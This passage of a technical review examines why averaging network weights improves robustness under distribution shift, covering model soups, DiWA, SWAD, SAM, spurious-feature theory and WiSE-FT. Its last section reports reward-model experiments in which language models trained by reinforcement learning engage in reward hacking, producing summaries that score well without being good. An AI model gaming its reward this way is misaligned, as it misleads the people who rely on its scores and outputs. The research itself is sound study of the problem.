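This is nearly the recipe for a model soup. Ramé and colleagues add the explanation and tests on DomainBed. They measured the diversity of two models as the ratio of their different errors to their shared errors. On the art images of Office-Home, more diverse sets of models gained more from averaging, and the same increase in diversity raised the gain more when they averaged more models. The factor $(M-1)/M$ in front of the covariance predicts this larger effect. Models from separate runs were also more diverse than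 models saved at different points of one run.

But there is a trade-off between diversity and locality. The next table shows accuracies (%) on the same art images for 20 models. A single model scored 62.9%.

| Start of the final classifier | Training settings | Weight average | Prediction ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Mild range | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different | Mild range | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Shared | Extreme range | 56.6 | 64.3 |

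As the previous section noted, different starting classifiers and extreme settings can both hurt a weight average. The ensemble benefited from the diversity of the different classifiers. The extreme settings also produced worse individual models, but they hurt the ensemble much less than the weight average.

Training models to differ doesn't seem to help either. Xu (2023), in *Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Few-Shot Domain Adaptation*, trained models in pairs and penalized each pair for having similar gradients. Averaging 40 of these models gave 88.5% on PACS, and averaging 30 gave 77.9% on VLCS. DiWA had reached 88.7% and 78.4% with 20 ordinary runs. Xu also found that increasing the number of models from two to six usually helped a lot, but adding more beyond 20 made almost no difference, a pattern much like that of the sums in the first table.

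### More diversity from other tasks

Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Model Ratatouille*, found another source of diversity in the weights from which each run starts. They first fine-tune copies of the pretrained model on different auxiliary tasks, then fine-tune each copy on the target task, with the same starting classifier, and average only at the end. For Office-Home, for example, four of the 20 runs started directly from the ImageNet weights, and the other 16 were first fine-tuned on PACS, VLCS, Terra Incognita or DomainNet, four on each.

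The table gives accuracies (%) on the hidden environments of DomainBed. All methods start from a classifier trained on top of the frozen pretrained network.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on held-out data | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
| Average along one run | 87.8 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 46.6 | 67.1 |
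| Prediction ensemble of 20 | 88.1 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 67.2 |
| DiWA, 20 models | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, 60 models | 89.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| Ratatouille, 20 models | 89.5 | 78.5 | 73.1 | 51.8 | 47.5 | 68.1 |
| Ratatouille, 60 models | 89.8 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 68.3 |

On DomainBed, DiWA scores 2.0 points higher than a single model trained in the same way when it averages 20 models, and 2.4 points higher when it averages 60. Its 68.0% is almost five points above the published 63.3% for ordinary training, but about half of that difference comes from better training settings and a better starting classifier.

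Averaging models from a single run gave 1.5 of those 2.0 points, even though models from the same run are highly correlated. This somewhat weakens the argument that separate runs are needed for diversity. Separate runs mattered more on the art images of Office-Home, where averaging within one run gained 2.1 points and averaging across 20 runs gained 4.4.

Averaged across datasets, the best single model scored 65.6% with or without an auxiliary task. On Terra Incognita, the best single model did much worse with an auxiliary task (46.7% instead of 50.4%), yet the average of all 20 models was slightly better than the DiWA average. This fits the variance account well, since the models were individually no better but differed more from one another. Variance reduction doesn't fully explain the results on PACS, where the auxiliary tasks also raised the best single model's accuracy by 3.1 points.

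Ramé and colleagues also varied the mix of starting points and found that the average worked best when about half of the models had first been fine-tuned on DomainNet and half had started directly from ImageNet. On data from the training environments, the models disagreed less and averaging helped less than under distribution shift. This supports the link between shift and variance without assuming the kernel regime.

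The method fails if the auxiliary and target tasks are both too far from the pretraining data. With microscope images of cells as an auxiliary task, linear mode connectivity did not hold when the target task was Terra Incognita or images of tumour tissue. But the cell images could still help on Office-Home, which is closer to ImageNet.

### Flat minima

The older explanation comes from work on averaging weights along one training run. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, the learning rate stays high or rises and falls in cycles, so the weights keep moving around the edge of a region of good solutions. Their mean lies closer to the centre. The training loss and the test error have similar shapes as functions of the weights, but are slightly shifted from each other. Such a shift can leave a point at the edge of a wide region with high test error, while one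 in the middle is still good.

For example, suppose the loss near its minimum is $h\theta^2/2$, where $h$ is the curvature, and the minimum on the test data is 0.5 away from the old one. A network at the old minimum then has an extra test loss of $0.125h$, which is 0.25 in a flat valley with $h = 2$ and 2.5 in a sharp one with $h = 20$.

The averaged networks often had a slightly higher training loss than ordinary ones, but lower test error. On ImageNet, ten passes of this averaging raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.8 points.

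Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, applied the idea to distribution shift, where the loss surface should move further. Their method averages the weights after every training step, not just once every few passes over the data. It starts when the loss on held-out data stops falling and ends when that loss has clearly risen again. They also prove a bound on the error $\mathcal{E}_T$ in a new environment $T$:

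$$\mathcal{E}_T(\theta) < \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \gamma} \hat{\mathcal{E}}_D(\theta + \epsilon) + \frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} \text{Div}(D_i, T) + \text{confidence term}$$

The first term is the worst training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the weights, which is low in a flat region. The second term measures how far the inputs of the $I$ training environments $D_i$ are from those of $T$. The confidence term accounts for the limited number of training examples.

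On the five DomainBed datasets, SWAD averaged 66.9% accuracy, compared with the published 63.3% for ordinary training and 64.2% in Cha and colleagues' own rerun. On PACS, it also found flatter solutions than any other method they tested. To check that the gain wasn't simply better learning in general, they compared SWAD with CutMix, which trains on images pasted together from two pictures. CutMix raised accuracy on the training environments of PACS from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered it on the hidden ones from 85.3% to 83.8%, while SWAD raised both, to 97.7% and 87.1%. When they trained on ImageNet, SWAD gained 0.5 points on ordinary test images and 2.1 on ImageNet-R.

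### Problems with the flatness explanation

Ramé and colleagues object that flatness does nothing about the shift itself. The bound adds the flatness and divergence terms, so a flatter solution lowers it by the same amount whether the shift is large or absent. The bound is also uninformative in the case that matters most here. If training uses only photographs and testing only sketches, the divergence term alone equals 1, which is already the maximum possible error. Cha and colleagues also assume that the same rule produces the labels in every environment, which excludes correlation shift, though they note that a term for it is easy to add.

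The confidence term is a problem even without shift. It contains $\sqrt{\ln N / m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $N$ is the number of balls of radius $\gamma$ needed to cover the space of weights. A ResNet-50 has about 23 million weights, and PACS has fewer than 10,000 images. Even if the whole space were only twice as wide as $\gamma$, this term would be about 40. With a term this large, the bound can't explain a gain of three points, though it can still suggest a method.

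The stronger objection comes from experiments with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which optimizes flatness directly. SAM minimizes the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights, rather than the loss at those weights. If flatness were what mattered, SAM should do about as well as averaging. In Cha and colleagues' experiments, SAM's mean accuracy on DomainBed was 64.5%, only 0.3 points above their rerun of ordinary training and 2.4 points below SWAD.

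On Office-Home, Ramé and colleagues found that averaging along a run was more accurate than SAM, even though SAM's solutions were at least about as flat. On PACS, SAM's solutions were less flat than SWAD's, so flatness could still explain SWAD's advantage there.

The results of combining averaging with SAM are even harder to explain by flatness. On Office-Home, averaging along a SAM run gave flatter solutions than either method alone, but lower accuracy under shift than averaging along an ordinary run. When SAM replaced ordinary training, SWAD's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 65.5% across DomainBed, and the accuracy of DiWA with 20 models fell from 67.3% to 66.7% on the art images.

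Cha and colleagues guessed that SAM makes the models along a run too similar, and Ramé and colleagues later measured much lower diversity along SAM runs. *Sharpness-diversity tradeoff* (2024) describes the same conflict in prediction ensembles whose members train with SAM. Combining SAM with averaging may do no harm when there is no shift, because variance matters less there. In Xu's experiment on CIFAR-100, averages of SAM models scored 84.3% and averages of models trained without SAM scored 84.1%.

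### Does flatness predict robustness at all?

Flatness is difficult to measure because the same function can look flat or sharp depending on how its weights are scaled. In the toy network $f(x) = b \cdot a \cdot x$ from earlier, with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$, the settings $a = b = 1$ and $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ give the same function. But the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, a common measure of sharpness, is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. Ramé and colleagues used this trace in their comparison with SAM, so their result partly shares this weakness.

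Adaptive sharpness avoids the problem by scaling each change to the size of the weight it changes. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether it predicts accuracy. Across 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, adaptive sharpness had a correlation close to zero or negative with error on ImageNet and its shifted variants. In several settings, sharper models consistently did better under shift. Sharpness correlated mostly with training choices such as the learning rate, which could help or hurt depending on the setting. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) also found that flatter CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet did worse under shift. Sharpness measured layer by layer better predicted how well a mixture of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights would do.

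More recent work disagrees about how to interpret this. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) argues that the right amount of sharpness depends on the function the network must learn. In its synthetic tasks, a tighter boundary between two classes made the solution sharper even when the network classified everything correctly. In its larger experiments, weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper solutions that were also more robust.

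*DGSAM* (2025) defends the flatness account by arguing that SAM flattens the wrong loss. SAM flattens the loss summed over all the training environments. This sum can be flat even where the individual losses are steep, if a change of weights that raises the loss in one environment lowers it in another. In a toy example with two environments, SAM converged to such a "fake" flat region even though a region that was flat in both was available. Methods that flatten each environment's loss separately may therefore do better than SAM did on DomainBed. This answers the objection that SAM alone does worse than averaging, but it doesn't explain why using SAM before averaging lowers accuracy. The variance account attributes that drop to the measured loss of diversity.

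The variance account is also incomplete, because it treats a weight average as an approximate ensemble. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning*, study how to train the members of a combination jointly. For common losses, choosing the best distribution of models for an ensemble is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. The problem is generally not convex when averaging low-rank adapters (compact fine-tuning updates), because the network's output is nonlinear in its weights. A set of models that is ideal for an ensemble may therefore average poorly, as the Office-Home models with different starting classifiers did.

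## How models with different spurious features correct each other

In the variance account, averaging helps because the models make different errors, but the source of those differences remains open. Lin and colleagues propose that the models rely on different spurious features. The average still uses all of these features but gives each one less weight, so it is usually wrong only when several of them point to the same wrong answer.

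### Images that both models get wrong

Lin and colleagues started from a surprising result about WiSE-FT, which here means an equal average of CLIP's pretrained and fine-tuned weights. The averaged model correctly classified a substantial number of images that both the pretrained and fine-tuned models got wrong, a pattern Lin and colleagues call "FalseFalseTrue". We might have expected it to gain only on images that one of the two got right. They found the pattern by sorting the images of ImageNet and its five variants into eight groups, according to which of the three models classified them correctly.

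On about 0.5% of the images in every dataset, both original models are right but the average is wrong. Lin and colleagues treat this share as an estimate of the random effects of averaging weights and subtract it from the FalseFalseTrue share.

They plot the resulting net shares without giving the values, but the accuracies give lower bounds for two variants, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The mixture's gain over the better original model equals the net share plus the gain on images that exactly one model gets right. On both variants, the net share was larger than the mixture's gain, so that gain is a lower bound on the net share.

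| Test set | Pretrained (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | WiSE-FT (%) | Gain over better model | Net FalseFalseTrue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 70.9 | 72.8 | 1.9 | – |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 | 78.7 | 1.1 | more than 1.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 36.7 | 52.2 | 2.4 | more than 2.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.2 | 46.3 | 53.9 | 5.7 | – |
| ObjectNet | 53.0 | 49.6 | 57.3 | 4.3 | – |

On those two variants, the second part of the gain must therefore be negative, meaning that the mixture did worse than the better of the two models on the images that exactly one of them got right.

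Subtracting the 0.5% is only a rough correction for chance. Under shift, there are many more images that both models get wrong, and the models are probably less certain about them, so a random disturbance could correct more errors than it introduces. The pattern also doesn't show which features the models use. Lin and colleagues address this with heat maps of the image regions that most affect each model's prediction. In their examples, the two original models rely on different regions and the mixture relies on more of them, but a few examples can't show how common this is.

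### Why the correction needs three classes

Suppose that in the training pictures, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One model learns to use shape and background, and another shape and fur. Both are then tested on a picture of a brown dog on grass.

| Model | Score for "dog" | Score for "cow" | Score for "camel" |
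|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each model misclassifies the image, but their average classifies it correctly. The shape adds 0.4 to the "dog" score in both models, so averaging leaves its contribution unchanged. The grass and the brown fur each affect only one model, so averaging halves their contributions.

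With two classes, an ensemble that averages two models' scores can't correct an example that both models get wrong. Both models score the wrong class above the right one, so their average does too. With more classes, the same is true whenever both models score the same wrong class above the right one. Averaging the models' weights instead can produce a model that scores the right class higher.

### A model with many spurious features

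Lin and colleagues develop the example into a theory with three equally common classes, $d_v$ invariant features and $d_s$ spurious features. Each feature has three possible values, one for each class, such as floor, grass and sand for the background. In training, every feature has the value that matches the class. In a new environment, the invariant features still match, but each spurious feature loses its link to the class with probability $p$ and then takes one of the three values at random. A spurious feature therefore has the value for the correct class with probability $1 - 2p/3$ and the value for each wrong class with probability $p/3$.

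A model learns $n_v$ of the invariant features and $n_s$ of the spurious ones. Every learned feature adds 1 to the score of the class it indicates, and the model chooses the class with the highest score. This simple rule depends on several assumptions:

- The training data is unlimited.
- The patterns for different features and classes are at right angles to one another and have equal length.
- The noise is too small to matter except in a tie.
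- The spurious links break independently of one another.

The accuracy in the theory is an average over random new environments. In the worst environment, every spurious feature indicates the same wrong class, and averaging models may not help.

Suppose each of two models learns two invariant and three spurious features, with no overlap between the models, and $p = 0.9$. A spurious feature then indicates the right class with probability 0.4 and each wrong class with probability 0.3. A single model can fail in two ways:

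- All three spurious features indicate the same wrong class, which beats the right class by 3 to 2. The probability is $2 \times 0.3^3 = 0.054$.
- Two indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other, which gives a tie at 2. The probability is $6 \times 0.3^3 = 0.162$, and the model gets half of these cases wrong.

The total error is $0.054 + 0.081 = 0.135$, so the accuracy is 86.5%. The ensemble has four invariant features and six spurious ones, so a wrong class needs at least four of the six to tie and at least five to win. The same kind of count gives an error of 0.027 and an accuracy of 97.3%. In simulations, Lin and colleagues obtained 86.6% and 97.4%. For general $p$, the accuracies are

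$$1 - \frac{5p^3}{27} \quad\text{(single model)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - \frac{2p^5}{81} - \frac{17p^6}{729} \quad\text{(ensemble)}$$

The paper's main text prints $1 - p^3/9$ for the single model, but its own proof and simulation support the formula above.

FalseFalseTrue cases, in which both models are wrong but the combined model is right, contribute little to this gain. The two models fail independently, so both are wrong on only $0.135^2$, or 1.8%, of the images. At least 9.0 of the 10.8 points must come from images that one of them gets right. The theory predicts that joint mistakes can be corrected, but it does not predict that these corrections exceed the whole gain, as they did on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

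Averaging also helps when there are two classes, even though it can't correct mistakes that both models make. If a broken link indicates either class at random, the same two models are each 90.9% accurate, and their ensemble is 96.1% accurate.

### The general theorem

For larger numbers of features, Lin and colleagues approximate the counts with a normal distribution. The right class leads a given wrong class by $n_v + (1-p)n_s$ on average, and the spread of this lead grows with $\sqrt{n_s}$. The accuracy of a single model is therefore

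$$F_p\!\left(\frac{(1-p)\,n_s + n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}\right)$$

where $F_p$ is an increasing function that depends on $p$. For a prediction ensemble of two models with $n_v, n_s$ and $n_v', n_s'$ features, of which they share $n_{so}$ spurious ones, it is

$$F_p\!\left(\frac{(1-p)(n_s + n_s') + n_v + n_v'}{\sqrt{n_s + n_s' + 2n_{so}}}\right)$$

In an example with $p = 0.9$, one model uses 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, and another uses 4 invariant and 20 spurious features, with no overlap. The expressions in brackets are $7/\sqrt{20} = 1.57$ and $6/\sqrt{20} = 1.34$ for the single models and $13/\sqrt{40} = 2.06$ for the ensemble. In simulation, the single models reached accuracies of 94.0% and 89.4%, and the ensemble reached 97.8%.

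The gain from averaging depends on how many spurious features the models share. If two equally good models share a fraction $\rho$ of them, averaging multiplies the expression in brackets by $\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$. This factor is 1.41 if they share none, 1.15 if they share half, and 1 (no gain) if they share all. The variance formula gives the same factor for two models whose deviations have correlation $\rho$. The theorem therefore also describes a form of variance reduction, but the randomness comes from which spurious links break rather than from the training run.

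The theorem doesn't show that a model generally improves by using more spurious features, though the paper's title, *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, might suggest this. Suppose two models use the same 5 invariant features and 20 spurious features each, with no spurious features in common, and again $p = 0.9$. Each model has a value of 1.57, and their ensemble has $14/\sqrt{40} = 2.21$. But a single model that uses the 5 invariant features and all 40 spurious ones has only $9/\sqrt{40} = 1.42$, which is lower than either original model. The ensemble does better because both models contribute the invariant features, so these count twice.

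For the same reason, adding a poor second model can reduce accuracy. If the second model has 20 spurious features and no invariant ones, the ensemble's value is also 1.42, and averaging gives lower accuracy than using the better model alone.

### Thirty-two coloured patches

To test the theory, Lin and colleagues created MultiColorMNIST, in which every image contains a handwritten digit and 32 coloured patches. In training, the digit determines the colour of each patch. In images of a 5, for example, the first patch is always white and the second is always yellow. In testing, each patch has probability $p$ of taking a colour chosen at random from ten. In the control version, SingleColorMNIST, all 32 patches have the same colour, so there is only one spurious feature.

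The experiment averaged the predictions of small networks trained identically except for their random starting weights. The table shows accuracies (%) on the shifted test images.

| $p$ | Many colours, 1 network | Many colours, 2 networks | Many colours, 16 networks | One colour, 1 network | One colour, 16 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.7 | 78.9 | 86.8 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| 0.8 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 64.9 | 27.9 | 27.8 |
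| 0.9 | 26.7 | 29.9 | 34.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

At $p = 0.8$, an ensemble of 16 models gains more than 15 points when there are many spurious features, but nothing when there is only one. When Lin and colleagues blacked out image patches, they found that each network depended on a different set of patches and that the ensemble depended on more patches than a single network did.

However, the networks may hardly have used the digit's shape. In the one-colour version at $p = 0.8$, the colour still matches the digit in $0.2 + 0.8/10$, or 28%, of the images, so a network using colour alone would get about the 27.9% accuracy observed. In the many-colour version, about nine of the 32 patches still match the right digit on average, while two or three match each wrong digit. An ensemble that uses more patches can therefore improve even if no member has learned the invariant feature.

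The result depends on the spurious features staying somewhat informative. If most of the patches indicated the same wrong digit, an ensemble that used more of them would be wrong more often. The failure on Colored MNIST in Ramé and colleagues' work is a single-feature example, in which the colour cue reverses.

### Why different seeds learn different features

The networks in this experiment had the same architecture and training data, so it isn't obvious why they should depend on different patches. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) offer an explanation for unshifted data. They assume that the data is "multi-view", meaning that each class has several features, any one of which is enough to identify it. A cow might be identifiable by its horns or by its udder, and most pictures might show both.

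A network that learns the horns first can classify most of the training pictures. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) describes the hypothesis that the network then memorizes the remaining 10% or so of the data, which is too little for it to learn another feature. The random starting weights can therefore determine which feature a network learns.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this happens in a two-layer network trained on such data. The single networks fit the training data perfectly, but their test errors differ from those of the combinations as follows, where $\mu$ is a constant that depends on the data.

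| Model | Test error |
|---|---|
| One network | Between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$ |
| Prediction ensemble of several networks | At most $0.01\mu$ |
| One network trained to match the ensemble's outputs | At most $0.01\mu$ |
| One network trained to match another single network's outputs | At most $0.26\mu$ |

A simple example shows how such numbers could arise. Suppose each class has two features, either of which is enough to identify it, and $\mu$ is the share of pictures that show only one of them. A network that has learned one feature at random fails on about half of those pictures, so its error is about $\mu/2$. If it also learns the feature that another randomly chosen network has learned, it has both features half the time, and its average error falls to about $\mu/4$.

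Allen-Zhu and Li also ran experiments on CIFAR-100. Ten separately trained copies of one image network averaged 76.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and their ensemble reached 81.1%. Training the sum of the ten copies as one large network gave 73.2%, so size doesn't explain the gain. A single network trained to match the ensemble's outputs reached 79.0%, which suggests it learned many of the features individual networks had missed.

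The small differences in accuracy between seeds, which they take as evidence against the variance explanation, don't rule it out. That explanation concerns how much predictions for the same input vary between seeds, and two networks can both be 76% accurate and still disagree about many images.

The theorem supports only part of Lin and colleagues' account. It shows that separately trained networks can learn different features, but it assumes that all of these features are valid and that the test data has no shift. Its networks also start from different random weights, whereas fine-tuned models start from the same pretrained weights and, as Neyshabur and colleagues found, tend to make the same mistakes. Changing only the seed may therefore produce less variety in a model soup than in a deep ensemble.

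### When one model is too confident

The average of the two dog classifiers is correct only because their scores are similar in size. If we multiply the second model's scores by 5, they become $(2, 0, 3)$, and the average becomes $(1.2, 0.3, 1.5)$. The answer is now "camel" because the more confident model outweighs the other. In the case with two invariant and three spurious features per model, making one model's scores more than five times as large lowers the ensemble's accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5%.

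Lin and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in WiSE-FT. The pretrained CLIP model was well calibrated, but the fine-tuned model's average confidence on ImageNet-A was over 70%, while its accuracy was 37%. When only the pretrained model was right, the fine-tuned model's margin for its wrong answer was usually larger than the pretrained model's margin for the right one. This would explain why WiSE-FT did badly on some of the images that one model got right. Wortsman and colleagues had seen the opposite tendency on most of the variants, but in models with only the last layer fine-tuned.

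Their remedy, called BANG (balanced averaging), changes how the model is fine-tuned before its weights are averaged with the pretrained ones. It uses two standard methods that reduce overconfidence:

- **Label smoothing** trains the model toward a probability below 1 for the right label, such as 0.9, and spreads the rest over the other labels.
- **Mixup** trains it on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions.

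With both methods, accuracy averaged 64.9% on the five ImageNet variants, compared with 63.0% for WiSE-FT. Accuracy on ImageNet itself barely changed. The gain was 6.0 points on ImageNet-A but only 0.3 to 1.6 points on the other four variants.

Better calibration may not be the only reason, because the two methods also raised the fine-tuned model's own accuracy under shift from 53.8% to 56.6%. To separate the effects, Lin and colleagues kept the original fine-tuned model and reduced its share in the average, which raised accuracy from 63.0% to 64.1%. But they chose the best share separately for each shifted dataset, which is the same as tuning $\alpha$ in WiSE-FT on the test distribution. That should help even if calibration plays no role.

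Two other comparisons are more convincing. Label smoothing alone improved the fine-tuned model by 0.5 points under shift and the mixture by 0.9. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned models with many different settings and plotted each mixture's accuracy under shift against that of its fine-tuned member. BANG's mixture scored above the resulting curve, so its gain doesn't seem to come entirely from a more accurate fine-tuned model.

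### How this differs from cancelling

This account and the cancelling argument both rely on dilution, but the cancelling argument is hard to apply to WiSE-FT. That argument concerns several fine-tuning updates that share a component, whereas WiSE-FT has only one update and halves all of it, including the valid part. Lin and colleagues can explain WiSE-FT's gain because they treat the pretrained model as a second model with its own features.

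If that is right, WiSE-FT should help less when fine-tuning changes the model less. *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter Efficient Fine Tuning* (2025) reports that parameter-efficient methods, which train only a small number of weights, preserved more of CLIP's accuracy under shift than full fine-tuning did, and that mixing in the pretrained weights afterwards helped less. However, these methods had also lost less accuracy for the mixing to recover, so the result doesn't show that a difference in features was responsible.

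The two explanations also differ in how much the test data matters. In the cancelling argument, the run-specific part of the weights shrinks as we add models, whatever the test data looks like. In Lin and colleagues' theory, the benefit depends on whether the spurious features favor different wrong classes. For a dog with dotted fur on grass, the background model and the fur model both give scores of $(0.4, 0.6, 0)$, and so does their average. Each feature counts for half as much in the average, but both indicate "cow", so the average is as wrong as either model alone.

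Researchers could test how weight averaging helps by fine-tuning one pretrained model twice, so that one copy relies partly on background and the other partly on fur, and then averaging their weights. They would test the averaged model on brown dogs on grass, where the two cues indicate different wrong classes, and on dotted dogs on grass, where they indicate the same wrong class. If averaging removes features that only one model has, it should help on both sets. If it only reduces each feature's influence, it should help on the brown dogs but do little for the dotted ones.

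MultiColorMNIST provides only part of this test. The ensemble still responded to its members' patches, but a prediction ensemble runs every member, so it can hardly lose their features. Lin and colleagues didn't test weight averages on this dataset because they had no suitable pretrained model.

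## Why averaging weights can generalise better than averaging predictions

Averaging the weights of models that lie close together gives nearly the same predictions as ensembling them, according to the Taylor expansion. Yet the weight average often does slightly better under distribution shift, for example by 0.7 points with the 72 CLIP models and by 0.4 points with 20 models across DomainBed. The variance account doesn't explain these gaps. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) still called it unclear why averaging weights works as well as it does.

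Two closely related explanations start from the fact that deep networks multiply one layer's weights by the next layer's. If a feature passes through two layers, halving its strength in both leaves a quarter of its effect.

### From p to p squared

Ramé and colleagues, in their 2024 work on reward models, derive the difference in a simplified network with two layers. The first layer selects features of the input, and the second turns the selected features into a score. The derivation assumes the following:

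- The label $y$ is +1 or −1, for instance "cow" or "camel".
- Feature $j$ appears in the input as $y z_j$ plus a little noise, where $z_j$ is a fixed vector. The vectors of different features are at right angles.
- Each training run either selects feature $j$ completely ($f_j = 1$) or ignores it ($f_j = 0$). It selects the feature with probability $p_j$, independently of the other runs.
- The second layer learns the best weights for the selected features, which are $\omega = \sum_j f_j z_j$.

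The score of a single model is the product of the two layers:

$$r(x) \approx \Big(\sum_j f_j z_j\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_k f_k\, y z_k\Big) = y\sum_j f_j^2\,\|z_j\|^2 = y\sum_j f_j\,\|z_j\|^2$$

The products of different features vanish because their vectors are at right angles, and $f_j^2 = f_j$ because $f_j$ is 0 or 1. A prediction ensemble averages these scores. As the number of models grows, the average of $f_j$ approaches $p_j$:

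$$r_{\text{ens}}(x) \to y\sum_j p_j\,\|z_j\|^2$$

A weight average takes the mean of each layer before multiplying. Feature $j$ then has strength $p_j$ in the first layer and $p_j$ again in the second:

$$r_{\text{avg}}(x) \to y\sum_j p_j^2\,\|z_j\|^2$$

If 90% of runs learn one feature and 20% learn another, with vectors of equal length, the features have strengths of 0.9 and 0.2 in the ensemble, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. In the weight average, their strengths are 0.81 and 0.04, a ratio of about 20 to 1.

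This can change the prediction. Suppose a picture of a cow contains the common feature, which indicates "cow", and five such rare features, which indicate "camel". The ensemble's total is 0.9 for "cow" and 1.0 for "camel", so it classifies the picture incorrectly. The weight average's total is 0.81 for "cow" and 0.2 for "camel", so it classifies the picture correctly.

Ramé and colleagues add that in a network with $L$ layers the strength would be $p_j^L$. With three layers, the ratio in the example would be 91 to 1. This is the basis of their comparison with an AND-mask.

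### The effect with few models

The result above is for infinitely many models, but the finite case follows from the same assumptions. If $k_j$ of the $M$ models selected feature $j$, its strength is $k_j/M$ in the ensemble and $(k_j/M)^2$ in the weight average. The number $k_j$ has a binomial distribution, so $k_j/M$ has mean $p_j$ and variance $p_j(1-p_j)/M$. The expected strength in the weight average is therefore

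$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{k_j}{M}\Big)^2\Big] = p_j^2 + \frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{M}$$

| Models averaged | Feature with $p = 0.9$ | Feature with $p = 0.2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.855 | 0.12 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 0.825 | 0.067 | 12.4 |
| 20 | 0.815 | 0.048 | 17.0 |
| No limit | 0.81 | 0.04 | 20.3 |

The corresponding ratio for an ensemble is 4.5 whatever its size. Averaging the weights of two models only raises it to 7.1. There is a 4% chance that both models have learned the rare feature, in which case neither method weakens it. This limits what we can expect from the experiments with reward models, where every direct comparison between the two methods uses just two models.

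### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Ramé and colleagues tested the difference on reward models that judge summaries of Reddit posts. The training data consists of pairs of summaries, and a large language model, PaLM-L, labelled which summary in each pair was better. They swapped 25% of these labels and fine-tuned two small reward models with the same settings but a different data order. They compared the weight average and the ensemble of the two models on four sets of pairs. The summaries in the shifted pairs were written by different language models from those that wrote the training summaries.

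| Pairs of summaries | Approximate accuracy (%) | Weight average compared with ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | 45–49 | Much lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | 90 | Slightly lower |
| New pairs from the same distribution | 77 | Similar or higher |
| Shifted pairs | 71 | Higher |

On the swapped pairs, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better. A model that had learned nothing from the swapped labels would match about 23% of them, since it gets about 77% of new pairs right. These models matched nearly half, which means they had memorized many of the swapped labels. The weight average had memorized fewer than the ensemble.

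Under shift, averaging the weights of two reward models was consistently more accurate than averaging their predictions, but the gain was at most about two points across many pairs. Ramé and colleagues nonetheless call weight averaging "far better". When they trained on the original labels instead, the two methods had almost the same accuracy under shift, about 76%.

This pattern fits the derivation, because a model memorizes a wrong label by learning details peculiar to that example, and two runs can learn different details from the same wrong labels. Such details have a low $p_j$, so averaging the weights suppresses them more than averaging the predictions does. This also explains why weight averaging does slightly worse on correctly labelled training pairs, where memorizing helps.

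Still, Ramé and colleagues developed the derivation to explain this result, and they didn't measure any $p_j$ or track a known feature through the averaging. Any method that fits the training data less closely might produce the same pattern. A useful control would be a single model whose training stops when it has memorized as many wrong labels as the weight average. Varying the number of averaged models would also be a useful test, since the derivation predicts how quickly the memorized details should fade as models are added.

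Randomly swapped labels also differ from a shortcut because they have no pattern that a model could use on other examples. A preference for long summaries, by contrast, may help on most of the training set. The experiment therefore supports the claim that weight averaging reduces memorization, but provides little evidence about shortcuts.

### Training a language model against the average

Reward models are mainly used to train other models. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes summaries, and training adjusts its weights to raise the reward model's score. After a while, the language model tends to produce summaries that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

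For this test, Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models on the original labels, with varied learning rates, dropout and starting checkpoints. They ranked the models by accuracy on the shifted pairs and averaged the weights of the best six. They then compared a language model trained against this average for 3,500 steps with one trained against the best single reward model for 3,000 steps. PaLM-L, which had also labelled the training data, rated the first model's summaries better 79.4% of the time.

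This is good evidence that an average of six reward models gives a better training signal than one. But it is only weak evidence for the $p^2$ mechanism, because we would expect an improvement from variance reduction alone. The right comparison would be with a prediction ensemble of the same six models, but for computational reasons Ramé and colleagues tried prediction ensembles of only two.

Averaging the weights did work better in the two-model comparison, where a larger reward model with separate pretraining scored the results. The language model trained against the ensemble began reward hacking early and scored clearly lower than the one trained against the weight average. Weight averages also did better when the reward models were used only to pick the best of several finished summaries.

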